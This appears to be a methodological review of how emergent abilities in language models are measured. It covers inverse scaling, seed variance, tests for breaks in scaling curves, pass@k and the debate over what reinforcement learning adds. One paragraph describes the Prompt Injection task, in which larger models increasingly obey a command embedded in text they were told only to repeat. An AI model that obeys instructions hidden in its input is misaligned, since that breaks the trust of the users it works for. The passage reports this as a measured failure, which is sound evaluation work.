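A tester should save the log probability of every option, for every question and model, before any rescaling. The tester can calculate the share, the Brier score and accuracy from these, but can't recover the log probabilities from accuracy. They also allow a more useful comparison, the logarithm of the ratio of the right option's probability to that of the most probable wrong option. In the invented example, this value is −0.18, −0.10 and then +0.18. It crosses zero where accuracy flips, and the first two values show that the question was close to flipping. If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, sampling each question many times gives a rough substitute.

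The record should also state whether the test compares the letters A to D or the full text of the options. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the full text and adjusts for length, since long options would otherwise tend to rank lower because they have more tokens. It divides the loss on the correct option by the option's length in bytes, and ranks the options after adjusting for their length in characters. These choices can change the accuracy measured for the same model.

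Every graph needs a line for chance. With four options, chance is 25% for accuracy and for the share of probability on the correct answer, and 0.75 for the Brier score of a model that gives all four equal shares. Scores from guessing vary, so the line should be a band. On 300 two-option questions, a model that guesses will score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of runs. A model that scores clearly below that band must have picked up something about the questions to get them wrong so consistently.

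### Tasks on which larger models do worse

In 2022 and 2023 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected tasks of this kind. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that it drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, all in the lowest category. Entrants could check their tasks on GPT-3, so the organisers also ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to weed out results peculiar to one model family. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task, so mislabelled answers cannot explain the wins.

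One winner, NeQA, inserts the word "not" into ordinary questions. For example, a model must say what a beagle is not a type of, choosing between "dog" and "pigeon". Small models score at about chance. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOPs, many model families fall below chance, apparently because they have learned to link beagles with dogs but miss the negation. McKenzie and colleagues call answering the question without the "not" a distractor task, meaning an easier task that resembles the real one but has the opposite answer. A model that can do neither task scores at chance, and one that can do only the easier task scores below chance. If a larger model learns the real task, its score should recover.

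They suspect different causes for other winning tasks. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a quotation with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow", and larger models are more likely to give the version they have memorised. In Hindsight Neglect, the solved examples in the prompt all involve good bets that won or bad bets that lost, so a model can learn to judge a bet by its result. In Modus Tollens, the model has to say whether a valid argument is valid, and larger models may be copying a mistake that people often make. The right answer in Modus Tollens is always "Yes", so a model with a fixed preference for one word scores 0% or 100%, a flaw that a line marking chance accuracy would hide. Most model families went from nearly all right to nearly all wrong on this task.

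Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. On a task where the model must repeat a sentence without correcting its typing error, scores fell more steeply for models that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned to be helpful.

### Larger models sometimes recover

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one, so extending the earlier downward curves would have given the wrong prediction for more than half of the tasks.

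"Recover" may overstate these results, though. PaLM came in four sizes, so the upturn can depend on the largest model alone. On several of the six tasks, that model still did no better than the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model was close to chance. The paper suggests that distractor tasks explain the U-shape but does not test this. GPT-4, which McKenzie and colleagues later tested on five tasks, also gave mixed results. It was almost perfect on Modus Tollens but scored below chance, and below every GPT-3 model, on Memo Trap.

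Performance can also improve with scale and then worsen. In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalise a sentence that contains a command, and ignore the command. Loss improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs, as models learned to copy the pattern. It then worsened in every model family as they began to obey the command, so a safety tester who stopped at 10²¹ FLOPs would have missed the decline.

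The prompt matters here as much as it does for jumps. Adding one solved example, drawn at random from the same task, turned PaLM's four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat curves. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, Wei and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with model size on four tasks and were nearly perfect at every size on Modus Tollens. On one of the four, Redefine, scores rose with size because the small models did worse than before. Wei and colleagues scored the runs with spelled-out reasoning by exact match on a written answer, whereas the original test ranked the options, so both the prompt and the scoring had changed.

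Newer work also finds declines on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports them on 7.7% of problems, attributes them to larger models overthinking, and finds that a different prompt changes the pattern. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports that on the hardest exam questions, a smaller model allowed more computation while answering can beat a larger one allowed little. Comparisons across model sizes should therefore use the same prompt and the same limit on computation while answering.

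### Opposite trends inside one benchmark

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while scores on its easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and grouped each benchmark's questions by difficulty, with ten groups for MMLU. As scale increased, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then climbed steadily. The two patterns roughly offset each other up to a threshold, where scores on easy questions began their steady climb and the overall score rose sharply.

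Suppose four models of increasing size score 30, 36, 32 and 56% on the easy half of a test, and 20, 14, 18 and 24% on the hard half. Their averages are 25, 25, 25 and 40%. A tester who sees only the averages finds three models at chance and then a jump, although the scores on both halves changed at each step.

Wu and Lo built a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, on this pattern. It fits separate curves to easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and then combines them. In its favour, the opposite trends did not appear on tasks without a jump. But Wu and Lo set the threshold by hand, so the method is given in advance which models count as below it. They also graded difficulty by the results of the same small models whose curves they then fitted. Some questions count as hard only because those models happened to miss them, and other models will tend to do better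 on these whatever their size. On one task, scores on the easiest questions did not turn upwards before the threshold, so a forecaster would not see the warning sign. The forecasts are also sensitive to the type of curve, and the U-shape fades when accuracy replaces the continuous score.

Berti and colleagues object in their survey that researchers identify both the difficulty levels and the thresholds in retrospect. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the later work that comes closest to a test. The team, at ByteDance, sampled 100 answers per question from each of a series of small models and grouped the questions by how their success rates changed with size. They then forecast the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, with an average error of 1.55%. Grouping by difficulty helps predict how high the scores will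 be, but it did not predict the threshold, because the method drops groups that show no steady gain among the small models and estimates the full score from the rest. Most questions also improved steadily with size, contrary to what Wu and Lo's pattern would suggest, although success on sampled answers is a different measure from theirs.

A U-shaped average doesn't require a distractor. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks trained to count, with many runs at each size. The average over all runs was U-shaped because the number of failed runs changed with network size. The average over the successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, rose steadily with the networks' width.

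Irregular curves are common, so testers should expect some. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found sudden breakthroughs, changes of direction and curves with no trend across existing sets of models, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a count in which only 39% of tasks scaled reliably. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang studied several thousand models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jumps on any of twelve benchmarks, but many wavy or U-shaped curves. Those models come from many developers who used different data and training methods, so a dip at some size may reflect those differences rather than size itself.

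## Choosing the models to compare and testing for a break

Each point on a scaling curve represents a model, so the shape of the curve depends on which models the researchers chose. A poor choice can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, or hide a real one.

### Spacing, families and training data

If the models compared are far apart in size, their scores can't show whether performance jumped or climbed steadily between them. GPT-3's two largest versions, for example, differ 14-fold in compute. If accuracy rose steadily from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in compute, two models that far apart could score 10% and 90%, and the plot would show a jump of 80 points.

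Training more model sizes solves this but is expensive. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) instead adds intermediate checkpoints, copies of each model saved partway through training, which is cheaper. Checkpoints are imperfect substitutes for finished models because developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of training, and this last phase improves the scores.

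Mixing old and new models causes a different problem. Developers increasingly choose training data with the popular tests in mind, for example by including more multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't regard it as cheating. On a plot of MMLU accuracy against compute, newer models seem to make better use of compute, and high accuracy seems to emerge. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, old and new models followed the same scaling law, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Most of the emergent behaviour they examined disappeared, including cases that the choice of metric could not explain.

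Pooling model families can hide jumps too. If each family jumps at a different size, the combined scores will rise gradually with size. Pooling could have hidden jumps in the leaderboard study mentioned in the previous section, which found no sharp jumps across several thousand models.

A change in training data can produce a jump in scores without any change in model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the open model Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the 80 runs scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. If a developer trains its larger models on a different mix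 of data, the effect of the data will look like an effect of size in a plot of scores against size.

### One training run per size

Most published curves are based on a single training run at each model size. A second run with the same data and settings but a different seed starts from different random parameters and usually processes the text in a different order, so the resulting model can have different abilities.

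Zhao and colleagues measured how much networks of the same size can differ in performance. They trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. Once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens), some runs scored high and the rest low, with few in between. As the networks grew further, more of the runs scored high. The most common score jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures, but the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

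An invented example shows what this does to a scaling curve. Every run scores either 10 or 90, and only the chance of success changes with size:

| Size | Runs that score 90 | Mean of all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 15% | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 30% | 34 | 10 |
| 4 | 60% | 58 | 90 |
| 5 | 95% | 86 | 90 |

At size 3 the mean is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34, a score that no run gets. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 70% chance of seeing a single jump from 10 to 90. The jump is most likely to fall between sizes 3 and 4 (32%), but it could also come one step later (21%) or one step earlier (14%). In another 20% of cases the series rises, falls back and rises again. The researcher could not tell from any of these patterns that the chance of success had been growing steadily.

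A few extra runs are not enough to estimate the mean reliably. With three runs at size 3, there is a 34% chance that all of them fail, and their mean can only be 10, 37, 63 or 90. Ten runs will almost certainly include a success, but their mean still has a standard error of 12 points. Plotting each run separately reveals the two clusters after far fewer runs than a stable mean requires.

Zhao and colleagues also used a counting task, with 250 runs per size. Of the two seeds they picked as extremes, one gave a sharp jump across sizes and the other gave nearly a straight line. Keeping the seed number fixed across sizes, as many researchers do, doesn't make the runs comparable, because the same number produces unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes.

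Exact-match scoring could have created the clusters, so the team also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously. The clusters remained. They also appeared in the Qwen experiment when practice questions made up 10% of the mix, with one group of runs scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. The loss on the MMLU answers clustered as well, and a dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The ordinary training loss had only one peak. These results suggest that the scoring doesn't explain all of the clustering.

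The MMLU result shows less than it seems to, though, because the runs differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format. Runs in the low cluster failed to produce a valid option, and the high cluster starts at the score expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B always relearned the format from the 10% mix, but it made five passes through the data and the smaller model made only two, so size was not the only difference between them.

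Results can also vary more between training runs when the network is larger. Zhao's team trained networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two possible rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb and the other moves the main auxiliary, but only the second is correct English. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each network had learned to apply one rule consistently.

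### How much seeds matter in ordinary language models

Scores vary less between training runs on full-size benchmarks. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting parameters. They tested the models on 13 benchmarks, one of them in two formats, and the standard deviation between runs was below one percentage point in 12 of the 14 cases. The two exceptions, COPA and HumanEval, have only 100 and 164 questions.

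van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found similar stability in smaller models. Their design is a good one to copy: ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all with the same corpus and settings. Accuracy was consistent between seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training.

These results don't refute the findings of Zhao's team. On the standard version of MMLU, all ten of Madaan's models were still at about chance, so the experiment doesn't cover the stage at which MMLU scores jump. Madaan and colleagues then trained one model with 13 billion parameters, and its score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Nobody knows whether the score would have jumped at the same point in a second run.

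A stable average can also hide differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers question by question and found only moderate agreement between seeds (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same set of models for single skills. Some of the small models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The successful runs learned the skill at different times. Seed variation thus seems small for broad averages but large for a narrow skill that a model can only just learn.

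Fine-tuning adds its own variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first treated every difference between training recipes as a real effect. When it repeated one recipe with new seeds, the scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest.

### What one frontier run can show

A frontier model is usually too expensive to train twice, so its developer sees only one of the outcomes that training at that size could produce. If the new model has an ability that the last one lacked, greater scale may have made that ability certain, or only possible. The ability may also have been possible at the smaller scale but failed to appear in the earlier run by chance.

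This matters most when a test finds nothing. At size 3 in the example, a developer has a 70% chance of training a model without the ability. If the ability is dangerous, the test result is correct for that model, but another developer who follows the same recipe has a 30% chance of training a model that has the ability. A forecast for a planned model should therefore give both the chance that the model acquires the ability and the score it will get if it does. Zhao and colleagues recommend the same.

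Nobody has shown that complete frontier models cluster in this way. The evidence comes from toy networks, partly reset models and models with under a billion parameters. Luck could still matter at large scale, even though the repetition task became reliable as models grew. Each larger model also has harder abilities at the limit of what it can do, and those are the ones people call emergent. Developers could reduce this uncertainty at little expense by training several seeds at smaller sizes and publishing the spread of results.

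### Standard errors and smooth rivals

A test for a break should start with the noise in each point. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 10% on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95% range runs from about 6% to 14%. If two such models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, and a gap below about 6 points could easily be noise. GPT-3's rise from 0.9% to 8.4% on 2,000 sums is more than 11 standard errors, so the choice of questions can't explain it. Chance differences between training runs still could, because the standard error covers only the choice of questions. If a model has been trained with several seeds, the error bar has to include the spread between them too.

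The next step is to fit a smooth curve and a broken one to the same points. The smooth curve must be able to bend, because a test of one straight line against two would indicate a break in nearly every exact-match score. For example, exact match on a ten-token answer follows an S-shaped curve with no break, yet two straight segments would fit it far better than one.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, supply a standard formula for the broken curve. With one break, it relates a score y to a scale x by

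y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height, and f sets how gradual the change is. About four fifths of the change in slope happens while x grows by a factor of 10^(2f), which is 1.6 if f = 0.1 and 100 if f = 1. A paper that claims a sharp break should report f or something equivalent. Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one break as emergent, which includes nearly every curve plotted in their paper, even those that bend very gently.

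The formula has six constants with one break, and each further break adds three. With enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit alone is not evidence of a break. For a fairer test, the researcher sets aside the largest models, fits curves with no break, one break and so on to the rest, and keeps the version that best predicts the models set aside. The researcher then tests that version on points that played no part in the choice. Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones on forecasts of this kind, and theirs was the most accurate on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

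However, the formula can't forecast a sharp break from points that all lie before it. The team trained small networks on four-digit addition, with more than 1,000 seeds for each amount of training data. The break came at about 415 examples, but the forecast became accurate only once the fit included runs with 720 or more. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points from 415 upwards. They also fitted the formula to seven GPT-3 sizes and predicted the eighth. This worked on some tasks, but on many others seven points were far too few, because scores vary more between seeds when the number of parameters changes.

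Some methods assume that a break exists and only locate it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three connected straight lines to a training curve and takes the first join as the point of emergence. Other researchers take the steepest point, or the first value above a threshold. A join and a steepest point can also be found on a smooth curve, so finding them is not evidence of a break.

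### Searching many tasks

A researcher who tests 200 tasks at the usual 5% level should expect about ten false breaks even if every true curve is smooth. Dividing the level by the number of tasks, to 0.025% here, guards against this. Searching each curve for the best position of the break also makes false breaks more likely. To correct for this, the researcher can simulate many noisy datasets from the fitted smooth curve, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a break as convincing as the one in the real data.

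Berti and colleagues mention figure-of-speech detection and naming chemical elements among the BIG-Bench tasks with the most abrupt curves. Tasks singled out for abrupt curves need a second test. Fresh questions show whether the first set happened to favour the larger model, but ruling out a lucky training run requires retraining with new seeds, or at least testing another model family.

### What to report before claiming a break

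*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing continuous scores across both sizes and seeds, with the prompts held constant. Together with the problems above, that suggests a minimum for any paper that claims a break:

- the size, training compute and data of every model, with several models of one family on each side of the break;
- the number of training runs at each size and the score of each run;
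- the number of questions and the standard errors;
- a continuous score next to the headline one, from the same prompts;
- the fit of a smooth curve that can bend, and the errors of both curves on held-out points;
- how many tasks, scores and model families the researchers searched.

Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, suggest a threshold near 50 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token) for combining facts from different documents. They tested four models from different families and generations, none with more than about 13 billion active parameters. They ran only 15 trials per condition, so the standard errors reach 13 percentage points. They estimated the threshold by fitting an S-shaped curve with four constants to four data points, three from their own models and one from an earlier result for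 a 70-billion-parameter model. This leaves no data to test the fit. They report a 95% interval of 42 to 58 billion, but the natural logarithms they give for it, 23.1 and 25.4, convert to about 11 and 107 billion. When several copies of a model worked together, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 solved 80% of the problems, while the older 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 solved only 20%. Steele and Katz call the threshold "highly speculative", and it should not be cited as a finding.

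*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) has a better answer to the scoring objection. It reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and argues that no single metric could have produced them all. But measures of the same run tend to move together, so their agreement can't replace repeated runs.

Baherwani and colleagues meet more of the listed requirements, with five model sizes from one family, ten seeds at each size and a continuous score. The probability of the right token stays very low, then rises sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. They show this in plots but don't test it against a fitted smooth curve, and their main analysis uses one prompt per task. Zhao and colleagues have far more runs and a formal test for two clusters, but the networks they trained from scratch are tiny.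 The best-documented jumps are therefore in models much smaller than the ones that started the dispute.

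## Separating a new ability from better elicitation

A larger model can score higher because it has gained an ability, or because it has started to understand what the prompt asks for. In the second case, the smaller model may already have had the ability, but the test failed to bring it out. Bringing out an existing ability is called elicitation, and it can involve rewording the prompt, adding solved examples or training the model a little further. Poor elicitation can lower scores a lot. Among the partly reset Qwen models in the previous section, most of the runs that scored near zero on MMLU had not learned to answer in the required format.

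### In-context learning as an explanation

In-context learning means working out a task from the prompt, usually from solved examples, with no change to the model's parameters. Few-shot prompting relies on it. In instruction tuning, developers change the parameters by training the model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with a good response, so that it will follow instructions it hasn't seen before.

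In 2023, Lu and others studied how much emergent abilities depend on solved examples in the prompt, on instruction tuning and on chain-of-thought prompts. Their experiments, as Berti and colleagues describe them, separated these effects across 22 tasks and four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests command of linguistic form, and neither requires much reasoning. Lu's team concluded that the supposedly emergent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without adding real reasoning.

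The obvious objection is that in-context learning is itself an ability that grows with scale. On GPT-3's three-digit additions, for example, solved examples more than doubled the largest model's score, while most of the smaller models stayed near zero with the same help. If Lu's team is right, scale improved one general ability rather than dozens of separate ones, which would help forecasters because they could track that one ability. This does little to reduce concern about misuse, because anyone can put examples in a prompt.

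Testers can also measure in-context learning separately. Berti and colleagues describe Copain, a benchmark by Elhady and others that gives the model no instructions in words. The model sees a few solved cases, such as lists of numbers with the odd one picked out, and has to infer the rule. When Elhady's team trained Llama 2 further using only text in a new language, the model lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, long before its scores on ordinary tests fell behind those of a comparison model.

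Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made Lu's findings out of date, citing o3's score of 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. This is a weak reply, because o3 had been through the kind of further training that Lu's team tried to control for. Recent base models, which have had only pretraining, provide better counter-evidence. Some of them can solve competition mathematics problems with no examples in the prompt if given enough attempts, though their pretraining text may include a lot of test-like material.

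### Never right, or rarely right

A test with one attempt per problem can hardly distinguish a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries from one that never succeeds. Pass@k can. It is the chance that at least one of k independently sampled answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 1%, this gives 1% at k = 1 and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% at k = 100. Here are three invented models on a test with many problems:

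| Attempts (k) | Model A: 1% on every problem | Model B: 0.01% on every problem | Model C: always right on 1% of problems, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

At k = 1, models A and C both score 1%, and most people would call both failures. At k = 100, A scores 63% while C still scores 1%. Suppose a larger model solves each problem 60% of the time. At k = 1, the score rises from A's 1% to 60%, which looks like a new ability. At k = 100, it rises only from 63% to almost 100%, because A could already do the task and the larger model does it more reliably.

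In practice testers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, use this version because it is right on average, whereas putting c/n into the simpler formula gives values that are too low on average. A single problem still gives a noisy estimate. With 2 correct answers in 200, the formula gives 75% at k = 100, although the true value for a 1% success rate is 63%.

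Failing k attempts can't prove that an ability is absent, however large k is. With ordinary sampling, a model gives every possible token some probability, so pass@k approaches 100% on every problem as k grows. Saying that a model "never" solves a problem therefore has to mean that it solves it less often than some stated rate. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be about 1.2%. A model with a success rate of 0.5% fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time, so a problem can look unsolvable in one run and solvable in the next even though the model hasn't changed.

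### Yue's test of reinforcement learning

Pass@k became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0, and the size of the adjustment depends on its advantage:

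A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. This is a reason to expect that such training mostly strengthens what a model can already do.

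Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined whether reinforcement learning adds new ability by comparing open models before and after it. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks. They ran similar tests on programming and on problems with pictures. Neither version saw solved examples in its prompts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

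At large k, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. The programming results don't have this weakness, since a guess almost never passes a set of software tests.

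They also tested a model that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on solutions written by its stronger R1 model. The distilled model's curve stayed above the base model's at every k, which makes their main result more convincing because it shows that pass@k can detect a gain when there is one. Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning is weaker, since it rests on how predictable the trained model's answers are to the base model, token by token, on only two problems.

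Smaller tests support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Brief training mostly taught it to format its answers, though 2,000 further steps also raised accuracy from 30% to 41% when marking ignored format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points on a 14-billion-parameter model while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this result "decisive", but the fractions suggest a test of 30 problems, in which case the fall would be a single problem.

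Experiments with random rewards provide more striking evidence for elicitation. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that a Qwen model improves at mathematics even when the rewards are random numbers, which carry no information about mathematics. They explain that training on a narrow set of problems makes the model's most common answers even more common, which helps if those answers are usually right. The same training lowered an OLMo model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%.

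### Longer training and harder problems

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve if training goes on long enough. The company's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a prolonged run that took about 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers mixed mathematics with code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and took steps to keep the model's answers varied. Pass@1 accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but better elicitation could also produce such gains. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a compromise, in which early training narrows the range of solvable problems and prolonged training widens it.

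Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a new ability. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

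However, Chen and colleagues also found a gap in Yue's argument. An average can fall even if the model learns to solve some new problems, as long as it loses the ability to solve more. When they tracked individual problems, some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. Sampling luck could explain some of these changes. Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but Chen's formulation gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, which presumably pushes the model away from its usual mistakes.

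The best controlled evidence comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted an answer as right only if the reasoning was right too. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 steps, where the base model had scored near zero. Both camps may therefore be right about different problems. Yang Yue's team tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. The arithmetic experiments used models with only 100 million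 parameters, though, and real pretraining data has less clear limits.

Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit removes the limit. On one AIME problem, an untrained model succeeded in 3.9% of attempts. Training raised this to 10.2% with right-or-wrong rewards and to 92.2% with rewards for each correct step. They describe this as teaching a behaviour with almost no support in the base model, but a 3.9% success rate means a pass@128 of over 99%, so the model could already solve the problem by Yue's standard. When they first suppressed the right answer until the model never gave it, rewards for each correct step improved the intermediate reasoning, but final-answer accuracy stayed at 0%.

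Training on a few outside solutions can get a model past that barrier. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem up to 256 times and picked 20 that their model solved rarely or never. They trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to these, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher's solutions added new information, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could have produced the gain.

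Whether models learn to combine skills seems to depend on the task. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle where the player must reach a target from given numbers. Trained models reused partial solutions on larger puzzles and on expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, training improved individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

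### Agents that act over many turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might help agents more, since agents act, see the result and act again. A long task gives a model many chances to go wrong, and resampling the whole task doesn't make the model better at recovering from errors.

Zhai and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved five questions it had failed before training and failed one it had previously solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A second set of 100 questions, which needed two independent searches, showed the same split. Combined, the split was ten to two, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Even so, Zhai and colleagues think training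 mainly made the agent favour strategies it already had. *KARL* (2026) reports that a larger search agent improved at every number of attempts, including on prompts it had failed 16 times. However, an agent with a success rate as high as 17% could plausibly fail 16 times in a row, and those prompts came from the training data.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their base models on four interactive benchmarks as k increased. Yet when both faced the same situation, the trained model chose the better next step only 47% of the time in a programming task and 43% in a navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67% and 66%. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agent had few turns left to recover.

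The base model assigned the trained model's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but complete successful runs were about e²²⁸ times more probable under the trained model. That factor overstates the difference in ability because it is for one exact sequence of words, and many other sequences would also succeed. Still, it shows how small improvements in each step can add up to a performance that resampling the base model would practically never produce. For long tasks, "a new ability" and "better use of existing ones" may describe the same change.

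For short, familiar problems, the evidence suggests that training sharpens abilities the base model already has. Training may also add new abilities on problems just beyond what the base model can do, and in long interactive tasks. Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training would do to the largest models.

### Before calling an ability absent

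A tester who finds a score near zero should try to raise it before concluding anything, and should give the larger model in the comparison the same help.

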